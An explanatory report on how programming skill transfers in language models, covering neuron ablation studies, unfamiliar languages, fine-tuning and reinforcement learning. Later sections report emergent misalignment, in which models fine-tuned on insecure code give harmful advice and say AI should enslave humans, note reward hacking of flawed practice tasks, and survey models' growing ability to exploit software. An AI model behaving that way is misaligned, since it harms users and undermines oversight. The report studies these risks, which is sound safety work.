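In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied Code Llama and the general model Llama 3.1 as they translated between seven programming languages. The middle layers often held words from neither the source nor the target language. In one translation from Java to Rust, the logit lens showed "range" and "until", though Rust uses two dots to write a range of numbers. Most of the recognizable words in these layers were English, though many, such as "if" and "return", are also programming keywords.

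The researchers then looked for neurons specific to one language. A neuron here is a unit in a feed-forward layer, and it counts as active when its value is above zero. For English and each of 11 programming languages, they selected about 400 neurons that were active mainly on that language, set them to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each language.

Setting the English neurons to zero did little harm to code, but English neurons that can be removed without affecting other human languages are hard to find. By this measure, a model's other human languages depend more on its English than its code does.

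The experiment shows causally that some of what a model learns about English is irrelevant to code, which is hardly surprising. It is little evidence about whether code depends on the rest of what the model learned from prose. The method selects neurons that are rarely active on other languages, so it leaves out any that prose and code share. The 400 English neurons are also only about a thousandth of the total.

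Programming languages overlap more with one another. Kargaran and colleagues had trouble finding neurons in Llama 3.1 whose removal affected Java or C# without also affecting other programming languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports "universal" neurons that are critical for writing code in any of the languages it studied, along with others specific to one language. Both studies suggest that much of a model's programming ability is not tied to one language.

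All the models in these studies were trained on both prose and code, often from the same web page. The shared representations could come from that mixture, and a model trained only on prose might not have them. Researchers could test this with Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931. They could identify the neurons it uses to follow a procedure in old prose, fine-tune it on Python, and then set those neurons to zero. If its programs failed but its prose stayed grammatical, that would be direct evidence that its ability to code was built on its ability to follow procedures in prose.

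### Why brain scans don't settle the question

In people, understanding code seems to rely mostly on regions outside the language network. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned programmers as they worked through short problems in Python or ScratchJr, a graphical language for children, and the same problems written as sentences. Code strongly activated a network that people also use for mathematics, logic and other demanding tasks. The language network responded strongly to the sentences, but weakly or not at all to the code. These results don't rule out that prose can prepare a language model for programming, because a person comes to programming with years of problem-solving that didn't involve reading, whereas a language model has to acquire any such ability from text. The scans also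 show only which regions trained programmers use, not what earlier learning made programming easier to learn.

### Programming languages a model has barely seen

Testing a model on a new programming language separates its ability to program from its knowledge of the notation, which are hard to tell apart in Python. A model that has read a lot of code, but almost none in the new language, can program without knowing the notation, so its mistakes indicate which part of the skill carries over.

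Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested language models on Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages whose first stable versions appeared in 2024. On a set of hard problems, four models from 2024 and 2025 solved 59% to 89% in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in less common languages such as Lua and Haskell, and at most about 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. The models did better on simple exercises in Gleam and MoonBit, partly because the solution sometimes looks the same in a familiar language. For example, the volume of a cube is "l * l * l" in both MoonBit and Java.

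Most of the failures in the new languages were syntax errors. They made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of those of o3-mini, another OpenAI model. In established languages other than Java, the share was typically less than 10%. The models evidently didn't know the new notation, though they may also have made mistakes in logic that went undetected because the programs wouldn't run.

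Examples in the prompt helped somewhat. With five examples of Gleam code, the share of problems GPT-4o solved in one attempt rose from 7.6% to 15.5% on a translated version of HumanEval, but only from 1.0% to 1.2% on the hard problems. Training helped much more for Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

| Version of Qwen 2.5 Coder | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard |
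|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 6.5% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned on functions with descriptions | 24.7% | 3.0% | 34.7% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-trained on all available code and manuals | 33.0% | 12.5% | 41.6% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-trained, with instruction-following added | 56.2% | 26.1% | 50.7% | 32.6% |

Further pre-training did better than fine-tuning, probably because it could use more text. Only functions with a written description were suitable for fine-tuning, which left 0.5 million tokens of MoonBit, compared with 13.7 million for pre-training. Models normally learn a programming language from billions of tokens, so the rest of the skill must have come from what the model already knew.

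The last row of the table shows the effect of changing the parameters directly. Qwen's developers publish one version of the model that only continues text and another trained to follow instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues subtracted the parameters of the first from those of the second, then added the difference to the model they had pre-trained on Gleam or MoonBit. This took no further training and more than doubled the score on the hard Gleam problems. Instruction training can't have included much Gleam, so the addition combined skills that had been learned separately. It's unclear how much of the gain came from better programming and how much from better understanding of the prompt.

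### Learning a language while using it

More recent models can learn much of a new notation during the task. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, gave three models the manual for Cangjie, a language that Huawei released in June 2024. Over up to 15 turns, the models could search the manual, run trial code and check a solution against some of the tests. Their scores on 155 problems adapted from HumanEval were as follows.

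| Model | No help | Searching the manual only | Searching the manual and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

Claude's high starting score suggests that its training data included some Cangjie, so DeepSeek and Qwen are better evidence of learning from the manual. Qwen's score fell to 53.5% when Shen and colleagues removed its tools for running and submitting code but left it all the search tools. The removed tools had also told Qwen whether a solution passed the sample tests, so some of the gain from running code may come from repeated attempts rather than better knowledge of Cangjie.

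The scores also help separate errors in notation from errors in logic. When the models could only search the manual, 52% to 70% of their programs compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid Cangjie, and 90% to 94% of those passed every test. So when the models got the notation right, they usually had the right method too. Programs for easier problems probably compile more often, which would raise the pass rate. The models may also have remembered Python solutions to HumanEval and translated them, although that would still be a transfer of logic between notations.

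Repairing code gave a similar result. Without help, DeepSeek fixed 18 of 32 faulty Cangjie programs, although it could write only about 3% of programs from scratch. The faulty programs already contained most of the notation, so the model only needed to find the error.

These experiments show that the logic of programming largely carries over from one notation to another, but the models had learned that logic from code. Talkie lacked both the logic and the notation. Its one-line programs and cipher answer don't show that it had learned much of the logic from old prose.

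### Gains between similar languages

If the logic is portable, learning one language should help a model most with languages of similar design. Giagnorio and colleagues found some evidence for this. The models they tested scored higher on Lua than on R, although GitHub has almost twice as many R projects. The researchers suggest that Lua's resemblance to Python helps the models.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, measured the effect in pre-training. They trained each model on 128 billion tokens. Half were in the language they tested, and the other half either repeated that text or came from a second language. Adding C# to Java lowered the loss on Java by 20.5% compared with repeating the Java. Adding TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript, lowered the loss on JavaScript by about 5%, and adding JavaScript lowered the loss on TypeScript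 by about 3%.

The Java result is probably too good to be typical. Java improved with every partner, but its loss after repetition was 0.903, far above JavaScript's 0.542, even though the same researchers found Java more predictable than JavaScript in other experiments. The run with repeated Java may have gone badly. The gains of 3% to 5% for JavaScript and TypeScript seem more representative.

Transfer also depended on the direction. Adding Python lowered the loss on Java by 0.054 and on JavaScript by 0.030, but adding most other languages to Python raised its loss slightly, by 0.007 to 0.021. Only Java lowered it, by 0.010.

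These gains are much smaller than Qwen's gain in MoonBit. The amount of training text in the target language can explain much of the difference, as it could for prose and Python. A model with 64 billion tokens of JavaScript in its training data can learn nearly everything it needs from them, but a model with 14 million tokens of MoonBit has to rely on what it learned from other data.

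## How skills spread during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pre-training, a model usually goes through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) says that recent advances in reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Most open research applies it to mathematics and code, where a computer can mark each attempt. A computer can't reliably mark legal advice or a letter of condolence, so any benefit to such tasks depends on transfer from tasks it can mark.

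The experiments on skills described below test this only in part, because researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on others that software can also score.

### Which properties of code matter in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on programs can improve a model's answers to questions that involve no programming. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They assembled 120,000 programming requests with answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote in ten programming languages, and the same number of requests and answers in ordinary English. They fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the code, the English or an even mixture, and compared them with the unchanged models.

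Across 14 starting models, training that included code gave the best result on 64% of the general-language tests, 86% of the tests of mathematics and code understanding, and every test of writing code. The advantage on general language is modest, because two of the four options included code and would give the best result about half the time if all four were equally good. The two sets of requests also came from different collections, so they differed in more than notation.

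The more informative experiments kept the requests fixed and damaged the code. Here is the last line of the averaging function from the start of this report, followed by two damaged versions:

```python
return sum(prices) / len(prices)
returnsum(prices)/len(prices)
return sum(var_1) / len(var_1)
```

The second line no longer has spaces, and the third no longer has a meaningful name. In other versions, Waheed and colleagues replaced keywords such as "if" with nonsense, or moved comments to the wrong place. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the programs as flowcharts, numbered steps in English, or pseudocode (an informal outline that keeps the loops and branches).

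Changes to layout and syntax generally lowered scores more than changes to names and comments, especially in mathematics and code. But on tests other than writing code, models fine-tuned on pseudocode or flowcharts often did as well as those fine-tuned on real programs, while those fine-tuned on numbered English steps generally did worst. The benefit seems to come from an explicit layout that shows the order of the steps and the conditions they depend on. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with long, step-by-step mathematical solutions suggested the same. A procedure apparently teaches a model less when it is written as prose.

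The scores for writing code are less reliable than the others. The small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, so Waheed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade them. A grader like this may give a good score to a program that looks right but is wrong.

In *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 35,974 Python solutions into ten kinds by method, such as string handling or dynamic programming (building an answer from stored answers to smaller problems). They fine-tuned six models on each kind separately, using 1,706 examples, and on an even mixture of the same size.

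The mixture raised all six models' average scores on five question-answering tests by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Its effects on mathematics and code varied by model. Qwen3, which had practised only code, gained 1.4 points in mathematics but lost 6.5 in code.

No type of program was best for every model and test. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, general utility code raised Llama 3.1's score by 7.6 points, while dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9. With the smaller Llama 3.2, utility code lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by 1.9. Yu and colleagues ran no significance tests, and with 660 combinations of model, program type and test, some large differences will occur by chance.

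The gain in question answering is more dependable because it appeared in all 60 models trained on a single kind of program. However, when the researchers left out two science tests in a check based on one run of each model, 15 of the 60 no longer showed a gain. If every kind of program helps, the benefit probably doesn't come from any particular method. The study has no comparison group fine-tuned on prose, so it can't show that the examples needed to be code.

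### Reinforcement learning on software repair

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3, Meta's general-purpose 70-billion-parameter model, to fix real software. The model received a bug report from GitHub and the contents of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem, and proposed changes.

Wei and colleagues scored the model's responses by comparing their text with the programmer's actual repair, because running the tests of so many different projects would have taken a lot of resources. A response in the wrong format scored −1. Any other response scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its changes resembled the programmer's. The model made 16 attempts at each fault, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

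Suppose four attempts score −1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.15, so training favours even the attempt that scored 0.2, which is probably a bad repair. When malformed responses are common, this method mainly rewards the model for getting the format right. It can also penalize a good repair that looks different from the programmer's.

The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified by generating 500 candidate repairs for each fault and using tests it had written to help choose one. Wei and colleagues also ran a simpler comparison, in which they gave each model the files that needed changing and allowed a single attempt. The starting model solved 5.4% of the tasks, a conventionally fine-tuned version solved 29.6%, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 34.8%.

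But only 12.2% of the starting model's responses were in the right format. It solved about 44% of the tasks for which it gave a valid response, compared with 36% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Those tasks may have been easier than average, so the starting model wasn't necessarily better at repair. Still, much of the gain probably came from learning the format.

Wei and colleagues then tested the models on other tasks:

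| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Programs that use software libraries, two versions | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
| Working out a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
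| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Reinforcement learning on repair lowered none of these scores, but it helped less than the researchers suggest in their summary. They say the model improved on all five kinds of task, but its scores on using libraries didn't change. The gain in mathematics falls from 10.5 points to 2.8 when the grading also accepts another common answer format. The model solved about six more problems on HumanEval+ and gained a third of a point on MMLU.

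The largest gain that doesn't depend on format was in working out what a program does without running it. The fine-tuned version gained almost as much, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for this. Fine-tuning reduced other skills, even though Wei and colleagues had added general coding and conversation data to the training set.

### Practising mathematics and getting better at code

Reinforcement learning also transferred better than fine-tuning when all the training problems were mathematical. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model not yet trained to follow instructions. They trained one version with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They fine-tuned two others on a larger Qwen model's correct solutions to the same problems, one on solutions with long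 reasoning and the other on more direct answers.

| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned, long reasoning | Fine-tuned, direct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Competition programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
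| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by almost 11 points, while fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems lowered it. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 published models, though those differed in many other ways. Some gains in the table may not be transfer of mathematical skill. All three versions improved greatly at planning, so the starting model may have been failing for a simple reason, such as not giving its answer in the expected form.

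Huan and colleagues also summarize transfer in an index:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The test scores are a better guide than this index, which can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. The version fine-tuned on direct answers did worse than the reinforcement learning version on three of the four other reasoning tests, but its index for those tests is 741.5, against 79.6 for reinforcement learning.

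The difference between the two methods may depend on who wrote the answers. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x. Fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log π(y | x) over answers from another source. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work to show that one form of reinforcement learning minimizes the same quantity, averaged over the model's own correct answers. Those answers are already fairly probable under the model, so it can learn from them without changing much else. Imitating another model may require it to change its behavior more broadly.

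The explanation doesn't exactly match Huan and colleagues' experiment, because their form of reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. But their analysis of word choice fits it. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the probabilities of words that organize an argument, such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning changed many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the task. SWE-RL offers weaker support. Its fine-tuning data included solutions generated by the starting model, and the resulting performance losses were much smaller than in Huan and colleagues' study.

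Huan and colleagues' measure of change inside the network is less convincing. On tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was practically the same with reinforcement learning (36.9) as with fine-tuning on long reasoning (38.2), even though the average scores were 53.2 with reinforcement learning and 21.1 with fine-tuning.

### When practice costs another skill

Song and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved coding, this time in a model with only 0.76 billion parameters. When they mixed in ordinary training text, partly to stop the model forgetting what it had learned earlier, coding got worse. The first column shows the percentage of training tokens that came from this text.

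| Training | Python exercises (MBPP+) | HumanEval+ | Science questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.1% | 12.0% | 51.0% |
| Mathematics only | 25.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% |
| With 0.5% ordinary text | 21.1% | 12.0% | 62.0% |
| With 2% ordinary text | 19.2% | 11.6% | 67.0% |
| With 5% ordinary text | 21.0% | 10.9% | 65.1% |

Adding a little ordinary text greatly improved the science score but removed the gain in coding, and larger amounts left the model slightly worse at coding than before. A lack of code can't explain this, because about a quarter of the added text came from code collections. When Song and colleagues removed those collections from the 0.5% mixture, average coding accuracy rose from 16.5% to 18.7%. Replacing them with tested Python answers in a question-and-answer format didn't help. The cause remains unclear, but the timing matters. Accuracy reached 18.9% with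 a schedule that kept the same average share of ordinary text but stopped adding it halfway through training.

The original gain in coding came from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve occasionally, with no sign that it could solve new ones. Mathematics practice raised average accuracy with one attempt from 16.5% to 20.3%, but the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts stayed at about 45%. The added text lowered accuracy with one attempt but not with 32, so the model had evidently not lost the underlying ability.

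### Insecure code and harmful answers

A model can also acquire a general disposition from a narrow coding task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer was only code, with a security flaw and no warning to the user. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

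The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful advice, said that AI should enslave humans, or otherwise misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker recent models. These figures depend on the choice of questions, so they don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

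Three control groups help to narrow down the cause:

- **Secure code:** Betley and colleagues trained models in much the same way on code without the flaws.
- **Requested flaws:** They used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.
- **Harmful requests:** They trained models to comply with requests that they would normally refuse.

None of these groups developed similar broad misalignment. The second is the most informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Hiding a flaw in code that a user asked for looks malicious, and a model trained on such answers may learn to imitate a malicious assistant in general. The third group shows that the effect differs from a simple loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually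 still refused openly harmful requests.

The effect doesn't require training on code. Betley and colleagues also instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instructions. It became misaligned too, most strongly when the questions resembled the training data. Other researchers have found the effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and subtly harmful legal advice, with misalignment rates of up to 40% in one study. That study covered models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so small models aren't always immune.

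The format of the question also mattered for models trained on insecure code. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python strings, misalignment increased in all of these models, including some that had seemed unaffected. A test in ordinary prose could therefore miss misalignment that a model shows when it writes code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning weakening a model's safety training. Betley and colleagues found evidence that this is not the full explanation. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen 2.5 Coder that had only been pre-trained, so it had no later safety training to lose, and it still became misaligned. The evidence is imperfect because this model answered every question with code. The researchers had to place their questions inside a web-programming task, where it can be hard to tell an insecure answer from a malicious one.

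The disposition can also spread from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the same insecure code, generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. A model trained on another model's output might therefore pick up an unwanted disposition from data that look harmless.

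### What sets the reach of transfer

Overlap with pre-training seems to matter a lot. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects, one subject at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on another subject. They improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program does unless trained on that subject. The researchers suggest that Qwen had seen much more of the first three subjects in pre-training. This is plausible, but they infer it from the results and from general knowledge of Qwen's training.

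On this view, practice in one subject can bring out a skill learned in pre-training, but it's a poor substitute for direct practice in an unfamiliar subject. Tests that allow many attempts at each problem partly support this. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model did better than its starting version with a few attempts, but not with 64. Practice had made it more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. On logic puzzles, which it had practised directly, it solved problems that its starting version failed even with many attempts.

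Model size can change this result. A trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead on competition mathematics however many attempts the researchers allowed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a stronger starting model may find new lines of reasoning more easily. These reinforcement-learning experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how far the trend continues in the models leading developers now train.

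Task difficulty also matters. Practice in other subjects improved scores on easy programming tests such as HumanEval more than on the harder LiveCodeBench. Cheng and colleagues compared training a 7-billion-parameter model on mostly hard mathematics problems with training it on problems of all levels. The harder practice raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its HumanEval score from 82.3% to 73.1%.

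Training on more subjects avoids some of these losses. A model trained on all six subjects generally matched or beat the models trained on a single subject, though it had six times as many problems. Narrow training leaves large gaps even in strong models. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, solved 89.8% of a standard set of mathematics problems but scored 0.5% on a logic puzzle. Cheng and colleagues' model of the same size, trained on such puzzles, scored 45.2%.

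The breadth of a model's training can also affect how well it learns its next skill. Song and colleagues gave several of their mathematics models the same further reinforcement learning on code. The models whose mathematics training had included ordinary text started with lower coding accuracy than a model trained on that text beforehand, but they all finished with higher accuracy. The one with the most ordinary text did best. Coding accuracy before this last stage was therefore a poor guide to which model would finish with the highest accuracy.

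## From writing software to attacking it, and other dangerous skills

Practice at mathematics alone made Huan and colleagues' model better at programming. Developers welcome that kind of side effect. They would be less pleased if practice at repairing software also made a model better at breaking into it. The argument that this could happen has three steps:

1. Training on prose makes it cheaper to teach a model to code.
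2. The ability to code covers much of what it takes to find and exploit faults in software.
3. A developer who builds a general text system may therefore end up with one that can attack computers, without having aimed at that.

Training on prose makes code easier for a model to learn, but mainly when code is scarce. It made no visible difference to the final results of Codex, which was trained on a huge collection of Python. Leading developers have plenty of code and deliberately include it in pre-training, so transfer from prose probably explains little of what their models can do to software today. It would matter more for a model whose developer had left code out of its training, and for an outsider who wanted to add that skill.

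### Finding faults and exploiting them

Going from writing code to attacking it involves two skills, which the research organization Epoch AI separates in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). One is finding a vulnerability, a fault in a program that someone could misuse. The other is developing an exploit, which uses the fault to make the program do something its owner has not authorized.

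Finding flaws in software overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. For example, a function that averages a list of prices crashes if it doesn't handle an empty list. Noticing this takes the same reading of the code whether a programmer wants to add a check or an outsider wants to make the program fail.

Exploit development overlaps less with writing software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a strong coding model, helped find several security faults in version 147 of the Firefox browser but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describes a formal test built from those faults, with 250 attempts per model. Mythos Preview could reliably take full control of the test program and could do so through four different faults, while Opus 4.6 could use only one of the four, unreliably.

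The test shows that a model can be good at repairing software and spotting its weak points while being almost unable to exploit them. Coding ability seems to provide most of the skill needed to find weak points, but only part of the skill needed to exploit them. The test doesn't show how the model would do against a browser in normal use, because it left out some of the browser's usual defences and almost every successful run used the same two faults.

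Epoch AI's wider survey supports this. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from about the same time, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same faults for the same money. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily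 audited pieces of software in the world, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. If earlier models had already found nearly everything in curl, then models that were good at programming were also good at finding vulnerabilities well before Mythos caused alarm.

### How fast the ability has grown

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, as AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

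AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, AISI had tested a later version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

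No one defends the network in these simulations, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

To measure growth over time, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of narrower tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves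 open whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump.

The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimates for the newest models are much less certain. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the 2.5-million-token limit that AISI imposes to keep results comparable, so these tasks can only set a minimum for its ability.

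OpenAI's own ratings rose over the same period. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), the company treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical", which none of its earlier models had received. These ratings are weaker evidence than AISI's tests because OpenAI is judging its own products, although a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to restrict sales.

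### Three explanations for the growth

The measurements do not show where the ability came from. It could have transferred from general coding and reasoning, or the model could have learned it from a lot of writing about computer security in its training data. Or developers could have trained it deliberately.

Anthropic favours the transfer explanation. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the defensive programme, describes the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". (An agentic model works through a long task on its own, using tools.) Rathod (2026) quotes a more technical Anthropic post, which says that nobody explicitly trained these abilities and that they emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". A news article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, repeats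 as fact that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic's system card describes the training data only as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and does not give the share that concerns security. "Not explicitly trained" is also a narrow claim, since a practice task built from a real bug report can involve a security fault even if nobody chose it for that reason.

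A language model trained on web text and public code has almost certainly seen some material on attacking software. The public web holds security textbooks, official notices about vulnerabilities and solutions to old capture-the-flag challenges, and public code includes fixes with notes on what was wrong. As with the code in GPT-3's web data, even a tiny share of the training data could amount to a lot of text.

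Beren (2026) makes the case for deliberate training in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*. He works on training models, but says he has no inside information and calls the piece highly speculative. He points out that it is much easier to check whether an attack succeeded than to carry one out, which makes cyber tasks almost ideal for reinforcement learning. Free software to practise on is also plentiful, and Anthropic already had suitable test systems from its safety evaluations. His main evidence is that Mythos Preview improved enormously on cyber tasks, a good deal on software engineering and less on most other things. In his experience, a spike in one skill usually means that somebody trained for it.

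Mythos Preview was also ahead of trend overall, which makes that pattern weaker evidence. Anthropic combines many tests into an internal index of ability, and Rathod reports that the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one places the change in pace. Anthropic attributes the faster rise to particular advances by its human researchers.

A moderate general improvement can also produce a sudden jump on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the attack in 19% of attempts (0.95³²). At 98% per step, it will complete 52% (0.98³²). A gain of three points per step almost triples the number of completed attacks, with no training aimed at attacks. Real models can retry a failed step, so their success rate rises less steeply than this.

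Another possibility lies between transfer and deliberate training. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the newsletter writer uberdavid argues that reinforcement learning on ordinary coding rewards a kind of attack. Practice tasks have flaws, and a model that exploits them to score well without doing the work still gets the reward. In uberdavid's view, enough of this makes the model skilled at finding weak points in systems generally. Anthropic's system card describes training too generally to confirm this or rule it out.

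A developer with access to the training process could separate the three main explanations with experiments like these.

| Experiment | If transfer is the cause | If exposure is the cause | If deliberate training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove writing about security from pre-training and change nothing else | Cyber scores fall little | Cyber scores fall a lot | Cyber scores fall little, because the practice tasks remain |
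| Follow cyber scores during reinforcement learning on ordinary coding | They rise along with coding | They change little | They stay flat until security tasks begin |
| Test on a kind of fault that nobody had described before training | Some success | Mostly failure | Success only if the practice was varied |

AISI compared its figure of 4.7 months with METR's data on general software tasks, where task length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Transfer between the two skills would explain why the rates are so close, but so would developers training hard for both at once.

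According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability in Firefox. This slightly favours exposure as the explanation, although human researchers rarely find new classes either. Simple recall can't fully explain the results, because the model also found unpublished faults, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

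Transfer and exposure probably work together. Cheng and colleagues found that practice in one subject mainly improved other subjects that, they believe, pre-training had already covered well. If the same pattern holds here, practice at ordinary coding would help a model apply what it had learned about security in pre-training, and would do much less for a model whose pre-training had not covered security. It is not known whether Anthropic also trained for these skills deliberately.

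### If coding does not lead to hacking

A sceptic can use the same evidence against the whole argument, since a model may be able to attack software simply because it has read about attacking software. Coding and hacking would then be two skills that models learned from the same data and that improved together as models grew, without one leading to the other. None of the cyber tests described above can rule this out, because every model tested had read both kinds of material.

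The objection hardly changes the practical conclusion for a developer who trains on ordinary web text and code. That data already includes security material, so a model can still gain dangerous skills that nobody intended, and a large gain in coding is still a good reason to test for them. The objection does defeat the stronger claim that a model trained on code but on nothing about security would become dangerous anyway. If exposure to security material is the main cause, leaving it out of the training data could be an effective safeguard.

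If models learned to attack software through deliberate training, the conclusion would change more, because a developer could avoid the danger by leaving that training out. But Beren argues that skill in software engineering supplied the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. If so, a good coding model would need only a little more training to become a good attacker, whether or not its developer intended to give it that training.

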